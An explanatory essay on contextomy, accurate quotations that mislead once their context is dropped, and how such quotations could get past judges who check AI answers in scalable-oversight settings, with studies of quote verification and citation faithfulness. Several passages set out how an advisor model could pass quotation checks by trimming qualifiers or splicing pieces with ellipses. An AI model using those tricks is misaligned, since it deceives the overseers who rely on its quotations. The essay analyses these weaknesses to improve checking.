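# Accurate quotations taken out of context: can they mislead those who check AI answers?

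## How can an accurate quotation mislead?

Contextomy is the practice of quoting a source's words accurately but leaving out nearby words in a way that changes the quotation's meaning. The source here is the whole document, not just the page around the quotation. The practice is usually called quoting out of context, or quote mining in arguments about evolution. According to World Wide Words, a website on English vocabulary, the writer Milton Mayer coined the word "contextomy" in 1966. He wanted a name for how Julius Streicher, editor of the Nazi paper *Der Stürmer*, truncated Jewish religious texts so that they seemed to recommend greed, slavery and ritual murder. Film distributors and campaigners routinely use milder forms of contextomy.

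Quoting out of context can now also happen in answers from language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. People ask them about documents too long to read, and many systems attach quotations to their answers as evidence. A user can confirm in seconds that the quoted words are in the document. How much the user learns from this check depends on how far a genuine quotation can depart from the meaning of its source, and past cases of human quotation suggest that it can convey the opposite.

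In two 2005 articles, *Quoted Out of Context* and *Contextomy*, the communication scholar Matthew McGlone defines the fault as excluding nearby phrases or sentences that would have made the speaker's intention clear. Removing words from their context can't be the fault by itself, because every quotation does that. His experiments on readers suggest that the false impression can persist after they see the full passage. *Quoting Out of Context*, an entry in the Fallacy Files, an online catalogue of bad arguments, likewise counts only quotations whose meaning changes when the context is lost. It adds that the shorter a passage is, the more context contributes to its meaning.

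A reader can test a quotation by putting the missing words back and checking whether the quoted words now mean something else. If the meaning has changed, the quotation is a contextomy, even if only a single clause was missing. Otherwise the cut was harmless, however much it removed, so one sentence from a 600-page book can be a fair quotation.

### Neighbouring faults

Several other faults of quotation look similar, including invented quotations, which nobody wrote, and altered ones, which change real words. For example, *Vanity Fair* called the television series *Lost* "the most confusing, asinine, ridiculous—yet somehow addictively awesome—television show of all time", and the show's promoters changed this to "the most addictively awesome television show of all time".

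Misattribution credits real words to the wrong person, and Fallacy Files contains an example. Its entry on quoting out of context credits the motto "Text, without context, is pretext" to the American politician Jesse Jackson. A reader pointed out that Jackson was quoting the theologian Donald Carson, that Carson credits the line to his father, and that the full line ends "a pretext for a proof text" (a proof text is a verse of scripture cited to establish a doctrine). The site kept the motto and printed the correction in a footnote.

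Anyone who searches the named source for the quoted words will catch all of these, but not a contextomy, because its words do appear in the source.

Selective evidence is more closely related to quoting out of context. The quoter picks passages that mean what they seem to mean, but leaves out others from the same source that outweigh them. Lerone Bennett Jr., in a critical book on Abraham Lincoln, cited a letter in which Lincoln explained that he did not openly oppose the anti-immigrant Know-Nothing Party because "they are mostly my old political and personal friends". Lincoln meant this, as far as it goes. But the rest of the letter describes his break with those friends and the "painful necessity" he foresaw of taking an open stand against them. Reading the rest doesn't change what the quoted words mean, but it makes them weaker evidence about Lincoln.

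Not everyone distinguishes contextomy from selective evidence. Werner Cohn, an emeritus professor of sociology, suggested to Fallacy Files that describing the bombing of Dresden without mentioning the Second World War would also be contextomy. Under McGlone's definition it would not, because no quoted words have changed their meaning, although a reader might be just as badly misinformed. The distinction matters most to whoever has to find the fault, because they can usually detect a contextomy by reading the sentences next to the quotation but may have to read the whole document to find selective evidence.

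### How a cut changes the meaning

In the simplest case, the quotation leaves out a qualification. When a committee of the British House of Commons examined the evidence for homeopathy, the British Homeopathic Association cited a paper as finding "some evidence that homeopathic treatments are more effective than placebo". It left out the caveat immediately after, that the evidence was weak because the trials had poor methods, and that the better trials were more likely to come out negative.

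Opponents of evolution have long made the same kind of cut, on a larger scale, to Charles Darwin's passage on the eye in *On the Origin of Species*. They quote his concession that it seems absurd to suppose that natural selection could have formed so intricate an organ, but stop before his reply, which Wikipedia (2008) reproduces. Darwin argues that if useful gradations run from a very imperfect eye to a perfect one, if eyes vary and offspring inherit the variations, and if some variations help an animal when its conditions change, then the difficulty, "though insuperable by our imagination, can hardly be considered real". Like other careful writers, Darwin stated an objection at full strength before answering it, a habit that fills a text with quotable sentences the writer does not believe.

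Sometimes the missing words are the ones that show whose opinion it is. John Adams, the second American president, wrote "the best of all possible worlds, if there were no religion in it", and people who argue against religion cite these words as his view. Fallacy Files' *Familiar Contextomies*, a collection of such cases, prints the surrounding letter, in which Adams put the sentence in quotation marks. He wrote that he had been on the point of exclaiming it twenty times in his recent reading, but that he would then have been as fanatical as his boyhood priest and schoolmaster, and that without religion the world would be hell. The shortened quotation omits that Adams held the exclamation back and disagreed with it.

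Contextomy distorts some views less than others. The Adams quotation reverses his view, but a quotation from Oliver Wendell Holmes, the Supreme Court justice, only exaggerates his. Critics quote Holmes as holding that truth is "the majority vote of that nation that could lick all others". In the original, a 1918 law review article, he introduces this as something he used to say when he was young. He then defends only part of it, the idea that people test truth by reference to some majority, present or imagined, that shares their view. That theory of truth is debatable, but it isn't the view that might makes right.

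A quotation can also preserve an author's opinion but make it seem to apply to more than the author meant. Posters for the 1995 thriller *Se7en* carried the words "a small masterpiece" from Owen Gleiberman's review in *Entertainment Weekly*. Gleiberman had called the opening credit sequence "a small masterpiece of dementia" and given the film a B−.

Robert Kofahl, author of a creationist handbook, also quoted the writer John Reader out of context, as saying that "not many (if any) [fossil hominids] have held the stage for long". Kofahl offered this as evidence that science keeps discrediting its supposed human ancestors. Fallacy Files shows that Reader's previous sentence was about the latest fossil to be called the *oldest* evidence of mankind. Fossils lose that title quickly because people keep finding older ones, which if anything counts against Kofahl. Kofahl added the words in square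 brackets, which are meant to help readers who lack the context but here gave them the wrong context.

The last form joins two genuine passages as if they were continuous. The best-known recent case is *Trump: A Second Chance?*, a BBC *Panorama* documentary broadcast a week before the 2024 American election. It included a twelve-second clip from Donald Trump's speech of 6 January 2021, given before his supporters attacked the Capitol. Larson's *Trump's $10 billion defamation suit against BBC beats dismissal attempt*, for Bloomberg, reports that in the clip Trump tells the crowd that they are going to walk down to the Capitol, that he will be there with them, and that "we fight like hell". The remarks about walking to the Capitol and fighting came 55 minutes apart. In the speech itself, the line about walking to the Capitol led into a plan to "cheer on our brave senators and congressmen and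 women", according to *Appeals court rejects BBC's bid to dismiss President Trump's $10Billion lawsuit* (2026), on the news site Linda Ikeji's Blog. Michigan Public's *BBC apologizes for edit of Trump speech* (2025) says critics objected above all that the edit omitted a section in which Trump called for peaceful protest.

Each fragment of that quotation is genuine, but the sequence is not. Jeffrey Kuntz, the federal judge presiding over the resulting lawsuit, wrote that the trouble with the statement was "that Trump never said it". Klasfeld (2026), in *BBC calls its portrayal of Trump's Jan. 6 speech 'accurate'*, grants that the words were Trump's but not their order, which is compatible with Kuntz's description. In print, an ellipsis would at least have marked a gap, but film has no such mark unless the editor adds one.

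A printed quotation can mislead by joining separate remarks without an ellipsis to mark the gap. A 1990 book by Dixy Lee Ray and Lou Guzzo quotes Ben Bradlee, then editor of the *Washington Post*, as declaring "To hell with the news!" and then saying that his paper doesn't print the truth. According to the press critic Reed Irvine, whose account Fallacy Files reprints, the two remarks come from different occasions. The first was Bradlee's example of what journalists should be wary of saying, because it would bring them a "kooky constituency". The quotation leaves this out and so presents the remark as his own view.

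### Carelessness, deceit and truth

An accurate quotation can mislead without bad faith. In the retraction that Press Gazette's *BBC apologises but doesn't offer compensation to Trump over Panorama edit* reproduces, the BBC accepted that its edit "unintentionally created the impression" of one continuous stretch of speech, and so the mistaken impression of a direct call for violence. Trump's lawyers allege that the broadcaster set out "intentionally and maliciously" to mislead, as CBS News' *Federal judge denies motion to dismiss Trump's defamation case against the BBC* reports. Kuntz took a position between them in letting the defamation claim proceed on 10 November 2026, finding that the distance between the two remarks made it plausible that the BBC had been reckless. The difference matters in court because American law requires a public figure to show that the publisher knew a statement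 was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. But the twelve seconds of film give viewers the same false impression whatever the BBC intended.

In a 2010 talk on carbon emissions, Bill Gates said that the world had 6.8 billion people and was heading for about 9 billion, and that good work on vaccines and health care could "lower that by perhaps 10 or 15 percent". Some people who pass this on accuse him of planning a billion deaths. They leave out the end of his sentence, where he expects "an increase of about 1.3". Fallacy Files takes this to mean 1.3 billion more people, though it could also be a multiplier, since Gates was working through an equation with four factors. Either way, he was talking about slower growth. The site concedes that Gates should have been clearer and that some of those who misread him may have been honestly confused, while others twisted his words. A reader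 can't tell from the shortened quotation alone whether the person who cut it was confused or meant to mislead.

The claim that a quoter uses a contextomy to support may even be true. In its formal answer to the lawsuit, on 1 December 2026, the BBC argued that any implications of the clip were "true or substantially true". Klasfeld explains that the BBC meant that Trump's speech helped to incite the attack. The BBC also called the film's portrayal of the speech substantially accurate, which is hard to reconcile with the retraction. But one can believe that the speech helped to incite the attack and still hold that the clip misrepresents the speech, because bad evidence for a claim doesn't make the claim false.

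The courts have not settled the dispute. On the same day, an appeals court refused to overturn Kuntz's ruling, Larson reports in *US appeals court rejects BBC bid*. Two days later, the BBC asked for dismissal on the separate ground that Trump had failed to comply with court orders, according to Mollman (2026) in *Trump denies January 6 remarks in BBC lawsuit*.

Even if we set aside the quoter's intention, we need to know what the speaker meant to judge whether a quotation misleads, and that is sometimes hard to establish. Before the invasion of Iraq, Vice President Dick Cheney said of Saddam Hussein that "we believe he has, in fact, reconstituted nuclear weapons". Fallacy Files treats this sentence as a contextomy when it is quoted alone, because the rest of the interview concerns Iraq's pursuit of such weapons and Cheney later said that he had misspoken. A reader of the site disagreed, suspecting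 that Cheney had chosen an ambiguous sentence on purpose. The site replied that a claim that Iraq had working bombs would have frightened people off the war, and that quoting the line without the interview or the correction misleads in any case. The site's argument seems better, but the two sides disagreed despite having the same transcript. Anyone who tries to count contextomies will meet such cases.

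### A judge who sees only the quotations

Suppose a lawyer asks a model whether a 400-page contract allows early termination, and the model answers yes, with two quoted sentences. The lawyer could read the contract, but used the model to avoid having to. Researchers study such situations as part of scalable oversight, which covers methods for people or weaker models to supervise more knowledgeable or capable systems. In this research, the *judge* is the person or model that decides whether to accept an answer, often without having read the source.

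Such a judge is in a worse position than someone reading a film poster, who knows that the studio picked the words to sell tickets and can look up the review in a few minutes. The judge depends on quotations chosen by the model whose answer is in question, and the source may be too long or too technical to read. A program can confirm that the quoted words appear in the source, as it could for Adams's sentence about religion in his letter. But that doesn't show whether the words support the claim when read alone, or whether the source as a whole still supports it.

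Whether an accurate quotation misleads a judge largely depends on who else has read the source. In a *debate*, two models or people argue for opposing answers before the judge, so an opponent with access to the text has a reason to quote the missing sentence. In a *consultancy*, a single adviser argues alone, and the experimenters may have assigned that adviser the wrong answer. If the adviser leaves out a qualification, there is no opponent to supply it.

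## What does a quotation check verify, and what does it miss?

Finding the quoted words in the source is only the first of three checks on a quotation. Call the source *D*, the quotation *q* and the claim *c*:

- the *verbatim check*: does *q* appear in *D*?
- the *support check*: does *q*, read alone, support *c*?
- the *context check*: does *D* as a whole support *c*, once the checker has read the text around *q*?

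A quotation can pass the verbatim and support checks but fail the context check. Even if the source contains *q*, and *q* supports *c*, it doesn't follow that the source supports *c*. That inference can go wrong in two places.

A source can contain a sentence that its writer doesn't assert. John Adams's letter contains the sentence about a world without religion, but only as something he had stopped himself from exclaiming, so quoting it as his opinion is a contextomy, a quotation whose meaning is distorted by removing its context.

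Even if the source does assert *q*, *q* can support *c* without proving it. The probability of *c* given the quotation alone, *P*(*c* | *q*), can be high while the probability given the quotation and the rest of the source, *P*(*c* | *q*, *r*), is low. Quoting *q* and leaving out *r* is then selective evidence. If *q* proved *c*, *r* would make no difference, because in deductive logic extra premises never cancel a conclusion that already follows.

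### A worked example

Suppose that a report on a clinical trial contains these two (invented) sentences:

> The drug cut hospital admissions by 40% in the first month. The difference in total admissions had vanished by the sixth month, and more of the treated patients had died.

A doctor asks a model about the drug. The model answers that the drug keeps patients out of hospital and quotes the first sentence as evidence. The quotation passes the verbatim check because the sentence is in the report, but the claim fails the context check because the drug seems only to have postponed admissions, and more of the patients who took it died.

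The support check could go either way. A strict judge who sees only the quoted sentence would object that it covers one month, whereas the claim has no time limit. A more lenient judge would accept it, since 40% is a large effect and nothing in the quotation suggests that it faded. Small changes to the claim or the quotation make the result clearer:

| Quoted words | Claim | Verbatim check | Support check | Context check |
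|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The drug cut hospital admissions by 40% in the first month." | The drug cut hospital admissions by 40% in the first month. | passes | passes | passes |
| same | The drug keeps patients out of hospital for six months. | passes | fails | fails |
| same | The drug keeps patients out of hospital. | passes | depends on the judge | fails |
| same | The trial is evidence in favour of the drug. | passes | passes | fails |
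| same | More of the treated patients died. | passes | fails | passes |
| "The drug cut hospital admissions by 40%" | The drug cut hospital admissions by 40%. | passes | passes | fails |

A judge can reject the six-month claim without having seen the report, because it goes beyond the quoted sentence. But the quoted sentence supports the claim that the trial is evidence in favour of the drug, since a 40% cut in admissions counts in a drug's favour even if it lasted only a month. To object to this selective use of evidence, a judge has to know about the deaths and the later admissions.

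Ending the quotation before "in the first month" turns it into a contextomy. If the model then claims that the drug cut hospital admissions by 40%, the claim repeats the quotation word for word, so even the strictest judge would find that the quotation supports it. The judge needs the missing words to detect the error.

The claim about deaths goes wrong in the opposite direction. The report does support it, but the model has quoted the wrong sentence.

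In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a support check of this kind on answers to clinical questions. They gave fourteen language models 222 synthetic questions and sections of four medical guidelines on cardiovascular disease and diabetes, and told the models to back every claim with a verbatim quotation. One of the fourteen also judged all the answers, including its own, though the researchers saw no evidence that it favoured those. The judge saw only the question, the claim and the quotations, and decided whether the quotations supported the whole claim, part of it or none of it, or contradicted it.

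Such a judge can find only mismatches between the quotation and the claim. In *scope inflation*, for example, a model applies advice about patients with diabetes to all patients. In *strength inflation*, it turns "should" into "must". By far the most common fault was an *unsupported addition*. One model advised low-dose aspirin from the twelfth week of pregnancy, but its quotation recommended the aspirin without mentioning when to start.

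When a claim adds something its quotation doesn't support, the support may still be elsewhere in the source. Zhang, Chen and colleagues had a model search the guideline sections for the missing evidence, and for most of the better models it found much of what the quotations lacked. That comes closer to a context check, but the model didn't look for passages that would undermine a claim. It also skipped claims that had already passed, as the claim that the trial favours the drug would have. The researchers stress that a fully supported claim can be incorrect, incomplete or unsafe.

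### How programs match quotations

A verbatim check saves readers work even by itself. Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024), in *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, point out that when a quotation exactly matches its source, users only have to make sure it isn't out of context, whereas with a paraphrase they must also check the rewording. The annotators in their study took over 40% longer to verify paraphrased sentences than quoted ones. But the system cited each quotation within a snippet of about 1,000 characters, so there was little context to read. For a 400-page contract, checking the context is most of the work of verifying a quotation.

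The simplest verbatim check searches the source for the exact characters of the quotation. This rejects many accurate quotations, because the source may have curly quotation marks where the model wrote straight ones, or a reference number in the middle of a sentence. Programmers therefore often *normalise* both texts first, removing differences that shouldn't count. Zhang, Chen and colleagues convert everything to lower case, make quotation marks and dashes uniform, collapse repeated spaces, and remove reference markers, list bullets and table markup. This is mostly harmless, though removing table markup can join text from neighbouring cells into what looks like one sentence.

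*The Order in the Horse's Heart* (2026), a study that uses language models to find biblical allusions in Cormac McCarthy's fiction, relies on a looser search. Its program verifies a quotation from the King James Bible by searching the Bible for four-word fragments of the quotation. This kind of search can match a quotation despite small copying errors. But some fragments are common ("it came to pass" occurs hundreds of times in that translation), so a single match is weak evidence that the rest of a quotation is genuine.

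Ellipses are harder to deal with, because a quotation that contains one doesn't match any continuous stretch of the source. Zhang, Chen and colleagues accept such a quotation if the pieces that the ellipsis separates all occur in the cited section, in their original order. They ignore pieces shorter than ten characters, and at least two longer ones must remain. The following quotation from the invented trial report meets these conditions:

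> The drug cut hospital admissions by 40% … by the sixth month

Both pieces are in the report, in this order, and the ellipsis marks the gap. But "by the sixth month" comes from the sentence about the difference vanishing. The splice makes the drug appear to have a benefit by the sixth month that the trial did not find, and a judge who saw only this quotation would have no reason to reject a claim that it did. Because the rule ignores short pieces, a model could also insert its own word, such as "safely", between two ellipses, and the quotation would still match.

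This could have affected only a few of the citations in the study. Accepted quotations with an ellipsis made up 7.3% of the citations from one model and no more than 2.1% from any of the other thirteen. But the rule allows the pieces to be any distance apart within a section. A similar rule applied to the transcript of a whole speech could accept a quotation joining two remarks made 55 minutes apart, like those in the BBC's *Panorama* clip.

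Automatic summarisers have produced splices of this kind without anyone intending to deceive. *Extractive* summarisers copy sentences, or parts of sentences, verbatim from an article. Zhang, Wan and Bansal (2022), in *Extractive is not Faithful*, asked people to look for problems in 1,600 such summaries, made by 16 systems from 100 news articles. One article, about an Indian army team that planned to collect rubbish on Mount Everest, mentioned that more than 200 people had died attempting to climb the mountain. A summary joined "More than 200 climbers have died" to a later fragment, "to clean up the trash", so the climbers seemed to have died collecting rubbish.

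About 30% of the summaries had at least one problem, but not every problem gave a false impression. The most common, in 15.4% of summaries, was a pronoun or similar phrase with nothing clear to refer to. For instance, one summary opened with "That's why" and never gave the reason. Only 1.1% of summaries contained a false connection like the one about the climbers, while 3.9% contained a phrase that now referred to the wrong thing. Another 4.9% misled readers in other ways, such as by one-sided selection. The system with the fewest problems copied the first three sentences of each article. This suggests that continuous text keeps its meaning better than fragments do, although the opening of an article also has no earlier text to depend on.

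Ellipses can also preserve context. In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) wrote a few sample quotations as examples for a model. One answers a question about the southernmost point of mainland Europe. The source page has two lists of extreme points, one that includes islands and one for the mainland. The quotation consists of the heading "Mainland Europe", an ellipsis, and the line that names Punta de Tarifa in Spain. Without the heading, a reader couldn't tell which list the line came from. A check that rejected every ellipsis would have forced the model either to leave out the heading or to copy everything between it and the line.

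### GopherCite

The samples were for GopherCite, a question-answering system from the AI laboratory DeepMind. Much of the later work on verified quotations builds on its approach, in which a program makes sure that the quotation is verbatim and people judge whether it supports the answer.

GopherCite sent each question to Google Search and passed the resulting pages to Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. Gopher wrote several candidate answers, each with a claim, the title of a page and a quotation from that page. Special symbols marked where each part began and ended.

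These symbols let the program force quotations to be verbatim. A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each from candidates of varying probability. GopherCite could choose any token while writing its claim, but once it opened a quotation, the program blocked every token that would not continue a passage in the retrieved pages. The model could keep copying or close the quotation, but it could not paraphrase. Menick and colleagues call this *constrained sampling*.

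Even without the constraint, the model produced verbatim quotations about 75% of the time after brief training on good examples. Because the program was still a prototype, the researchers also penalised the model in later training for quotations that were too short or that differed from the source in anything other than capitalisation.

The claim comes before the quotation, so the model picks its evidence to suit an answer it has already written. One advantage of this order is that a user can supply a claim and have the model look for evidence. But Menick and colleagues do not try to guarantee that the quotation reflects why the model gave its answer.

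Paid raters then judged the answers on two criteria. An answer was *plausible* if it was "a reasonable reply to the question if you were having a conversation". It was *supported* if the evidence was "sufficient to convince you that the whole answer is true". An answer can meet either criterion without the other. Asked why strawberries have their seeds on the outside, GopherCite replied that they are the only fruit with seeds on the outside, and quoted a page with the same words. The raters found this answer supported but not plausible, since it doesn't explain why. GopherCite also gave an exact date for an event in a poem, but quoted lines without a date in them. The raters found that answer plausible but not supported.

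The raters were running a support check. They saw the quotation and the title of its page, but they had no link to the page and were instructed not to look anything up. They could reject an answer they happened to know was false, but they couldn't find out what came before or after the quotation. They were also told to assume that Wikipedia, the source in the sample task, was always correct. The instructions listed shorter evidence as a reason to prefer an answer, because it meant less to read, but a short quotation usually depends more on its context than a long one.

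The researchers used the raters' choices to train a *reward model*, a model that predicts which of two answers people will prefer. They used its scores to rank GopherCite's candidate answers, and trained GopherCite further to score higher. The reward model received only the quotation, not the rest of the page, so that it had the same material as the raters.

Raters found the best version's answers both plausible and supported 80% of the time on 115 questions from real Google searches. Answers and passages that people had selected for the same questions scored 83.5%, a difference within the margin of error. On 121 questions from a Reddit forum that asks for simple explanations, the best version scored 67%. When the system declined to answer the third of questions it was least sure about, its scores rose to about 90% on the Google questions and 80% on the Reddit questions.

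Raters accepted only 3.5% of correct answers when the researchers paired them with a random sentence from the right Wikipedia article, and 19.1% when they paired them with the article's first sentence. So the 2022 scores are decent evidence that GopherCite's quotations were relevant to its claims. They are no evidence about how many of those quotations were misleading, because nobody in the procedure compared them with the surrounding text.

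Menick and colleagues also tested GopherCite on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. Raters found 59.3% of the answers plausible and supported, but when they compared the same answers with a list of correct ones, they judged only 22.2% both true and informative. Asked what firemen do to houses that contain controversial books, GopherCite answered "burn them" and quoted a sentence about a fireman whose job is to burn outlawed books and the houses that hide them. Only the page title, *Fahrenheit 451*, showed that the fireman was a character in a novel. A context check would have caught the error, because an article about a novel isn't evidence of what real firemen do.

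Missing context explains only part of the gap. Asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a passage that plainly identifies the phrase as an advertising slogan. The raters also marked this answer as supported, though their comments suggest they knew it wasn't literally true. GopherCite could only give answers for which it had something to quote, and web pages rarely deny that a drink makes people grow wings, so a better answer was difficult to give.

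Menick and colleagues warn that "inline evidence does not rule out claims supported by cherry-picked evidence", and that their models can select misleading evidence even from authoritative sources. Their example is a study that seems convincing to someone who doesn't know that several other studies failed to replicate it. The contrary evidence is in other documents, so even checking the quotation against the rest of the study would not reveal it.

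As a possible remedy, they suggest an adversary, a second agent that looks for evidence against the claim and quotes it. This could help because a checker has to read everything in the source that might overturn a claim before passing it on the context check, but may need only one passage to reject it. The doctor who asked about the drug would not need to read the whole trial report if an adversary quoted the sentence about the deaths.

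Menick and colleagues took this suggestion from research on debate but did not test it themselves. Later debate experiments gave the debaters a tool for verifying quotations. Menick and colleagues would also use the adversary for claims that no short quotation can establish, such as that no American president was ever an AI researcher. Such a claim would stand if the adversary found no evidence against it. The reliability of this check depends on how well the adversary searches and whether it has any reason to search hard.

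## How often do language models quote accurately but misleadingly?

Nobody appears to have measured this directly. That would require collecting quotations that match the source and seem to support their claims, then counting how many turn out not to support them when read in context. Existing studies of ordinary answers, in which models gain nothing by persuading a judge, do only part of this. Some compare quotations with claims but not with the surrounding text. Others compare answers with whole documents, but those answers need not contain quotations.

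The figures from these studies range from 2 claims in 7,049 to 30.6% of 761,495 citations. Neither is an estimate of how often models quote out of context, and what can be learned about that from each figure depends on what the researchers counted.

### Genuine quotations that fall short of their claims

The most detailed figures on verbatim quotation come from Zhang and colleagues' test of clinical answers. A model wrote three questions for each of 74 subsections of the guidelines. One asked for a fact, one described a patient, and one asked how to discuss the options with a patient. All fourteen models received the same guideline sections for a given question, so differences between them don't come from how well they searched. Each answer was to be two or three short sentences, with short quotations.

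The researchers then put the answers through what they call a *claim funnel*. A program split each answer into sentences, and a model picked out the sentences that made a clinical claim. To pass, a claim needed a citation and at least one quotation that matched the cited section, and the judge had to find that the matching quotations supported the whole claim. Each percentage below is a share of all the claims a model made. The last column adds claims for which a later search of the guideline sections found the missing support.

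| Model | Claims | With a verbatim quotation | Fully supported by the quotation | Fully supported after the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 568 | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 536 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 612 | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 658 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 661 | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 345 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |
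| GPT-4.1 mini | 570 | 36.3% | 13.2% | 29.3% |

Claude Opus 5, a model from Anthropic, gave 1,065 quotations, all of which matched the guidelines word for word, and 98.0% of its claims had at least one. But the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of the claims, so checking that a quotation is verbatim does little to establish whether it supports the claim.

In nearly all of the other 60% or so of cases, the quotation supported part of the claim and had no bearing on the rest, so these cases shouldn't all be counted as misleading. For example, Opus 5 gave a starting date for aspirin that its quotation didn't mention. Opus 5 also writes long sentences, which contain more to support. Over half of its claims with matching quotations were at least 35 words long, and the judge found full support for 28.1% of those, compared with 59.3% of the claims under 25 words. Length explains only part of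 the result, since GPT-5.4 did better in every length band. Opus 5's original score was also slightly low by chance, as it scored 43.4% and 43.2% when Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment twice.

The search for missing evidence gives another reason not to read the shortfall as deception. Across the fourteen models, it found supporting text for 2,453 of the 2,607 partly supported claims that went beyond their quotations. The models had mostly left out words that would have supported their claims, whereas a contextomy leaves out words that would undermine the claim. Still, a habit of quoting too little could cause both kinds of omission, and a search for supporting text could not detect the second.

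### Where a contextomy would end up in these figures

Zhang and colleagues also sorted the failures by type, and some of the types sound close to contextomy. Adding up their counts for the fourteen models gives the following totals:

| Verdict on the claim, given the quotation | Claims | Share of 7,049 |
|---|---|---|
| Full support | 3,902 | 55.4% |
| Claim adds something the quotation doesn't mention | 2,725 | 38.7% |
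| Claim inflates the strength of the quotation | 293 | 4.2% |
| Claim inflates its scope | 115 | 1.6% |
| Claim turns an association into a cause | 12 | 0.2% |
| Quotation contradicts the claim | 2 | 0.03% |

In total, 420 claims (6.0%) overstated something in the quotation. For Claude Opus 5, it was 54 of 645 (8.4%). The total depends somewhat on the judge. When two other models judged the same answers, the totals were 379 and 298 overstated claims, with 6 and 11 contradictions.

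This kind of overstatement resembles contextomy because it leaves the reader with a claim stronger than the source's. But the reader can still see the dropped qualification in the quotation. The judge was instructed to call a claim an inflation of scope only if the quotation itself stated the narrower scope.

Suppose a guideline says "Adults with kidney disease should avoid this drug" (an invented sentence). If a model quotes it in full but claims that adults should avoid the drug, the judge can identify the inflated scope. If the model quotes only "should avoid this drug", the judge has no narrower scope to compare with the claim. It might note that the quotation doesn't mention adults, or it might accept the claim. Either way, the case is no longer among the 420. A model can thus improve its score by cutting the qualification from the quotation as well as from the claim.

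For a similar reason, the number of contradictions doesn't measure how often the models quoted misleadingly. A quotation that reverses its source's meaning usually agrees with the claim it accompanies, because it is used to support that claim. The judge would therefore have found almost no contradictions whether or not the models quoted out of context.

Any successful contextomies are therefore most likely to be among the 3,902 claims with full support. Their number is unknown because the judge was never given the sections the quotations came from. Two of the researchers labelled 70 pairs of claims and quotations by hand, and their labels agreed closely with the judge's (Cohen's kappa of 0.86 and 0.81, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). This is good evidence that the judge can do a support check, but it has no bearing on the context check.

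The aspirin example shows how such a judge has to trust that a quoted recommendation applies to the patient in the question. The quotation from Opus 5 begins mid-sentence, with "should be counseled about the benefits of low-dose (81 mg/day) aspirin", and leaves out the subject, so the judge can't tell from it who should be counselled. The judge's instructions allowed it to take the patient's details from the question, which is sensible if the guideline's recommendation covers that patient, as it may well do here. But if the recommendation covered only some other group of women, the judge couldn't detect the mistake from the quotation.

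Contextomies may be rare in this material because clinical guidelines mostly consist of recommendations that their authors endorse, whereas Darwin's chapter on difficulties and Adams's letter contain sentences that the writer goes on to reject. The questions were also easy in one respect, because the relevant text was known to exist, and Zhang and colleagues call the set-up close to a best case. A model that quotes guidelines fairly might do worse with court judgments, which set out the losing side's arguments at length. But guidelines also contain many conditions and exceptions, and leaving one out of a quotation could still mislead readers about who should receive a treatment.

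### Answers checked against the whole page

A judge that reads the source can notice problems that aren't visible in the quotation alone. *Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) used such a judge on a very large scale. The study took 11,200 questions from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange, 400 from each of 28 communities, on subjects such as medicine, law, cooking and programming. Ten models from five companies answered them using web search. The instructions didn't mention citations, so each model cited in its usual way.

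The researchers were then able to download the pages at 58.3% of the distinct addresses cited. After removing unusable extracts, such as those containing only code, they had 761,495 pairs, each made up of a passage from an answer and the page it cited. A language model, GPT-4o mini, rated how faithfully each passage reflected its page on a five-level scale. The examples in this table apply that scale to the invented trial report, in which the early fall in admissions didn't last and more of the treated patients died; they are not the researchers' own.

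| Level | Definition | Example of an answer | Counts as a failure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, supported | The page backs every claim | "Admissions fell by 40% in the first month." | No |
| 4, amplified | The page backs the claim, but the answer omits a critical qualifier | "The drug cuts admissions by 40%." | No |
| 3, contradicted | The answer states a hedged claim without the hedge, or reverses it | "Fewer of the treated patients died." | No |
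| 2, misattributed | The page has only tangential evidence | "The drug shortens hospital stays." | Yes |
| 1, fabricated | The page supports none of the claims | "The drug lowers blood pressure." | Yes |

Seo and colleagues' main result is that 30.6% of citations failed. They describe these citations in their abstract as distorting their sources, but a citation fails only at levels 1 and 2, where the claim is missing from the page or at most loosely connected to it. Answers that reverse the page's meaning or drop a critical qualifier don't count as failures.

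They draw the line there because a reader who opens the page can't verify a claim at level 1 or 2, whereas at levels 3 and 4 the page contains the claim "in some form". That is a reasonable way to count citations that lead nowhere, but it doesn't work for contextomy, because the reader will find the words of a misleading quotation on the page. If the passages had been quotations, the distorted ones would mostly have been at levels 3 and 4.

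Seo and colleagues write that most citations were either fully supported or fully fabricated, with "few intermediate distortions". They had to add 20 examples from each of the middle levels to their test of the judge to make sure these rare types were included. Yet when they also counted level 3 as a failure, the differences between models shrank, and the models' ranking changed more than under most other cut-offs they tried. These changes would be odd if almost no citations were at level 3. Even one per cent of the citations would be more than 7,600.

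Even an exact figure for levels 3 and 4 would describe paraphrases, or at least passages that need not quote anything. It isn't clear whether quotations would mislead more or less than these. A model that has to copy the source's words may be less able to drop a hedge from the middle of a sentence. But it can still stop copying before the hedge, and the quotation marks may then make the result more convincing than a paraphrase.

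The failure rate ranged from 12.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 44.9% for the worst model, and most of the variation was between companies. Part of that variation might come from how the researchers extracted the passages. Anthropic and Google supply the cited passage as a separate block, but for the other three companies a program took two sentences around each citation marker. Seo and colleagues point out that this window won't miss the sentence that relies on the source. But it can include a sentence that the citation doesn't apply to, and the judge may then mark the whole passage down.

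Another figure from the study is likely to be misquoted. For one model, 96.1% of responses contained at least one flawed citation. That total also includes citations to unsuitable types of page, such as a personal blog cited on a medical question, and to pages whose purpose conflicts with the user's, such as an advertisement cited for a factual question. A response can therefore be counted even if it represents its sources accurately.

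### Exact quotations from misread articles

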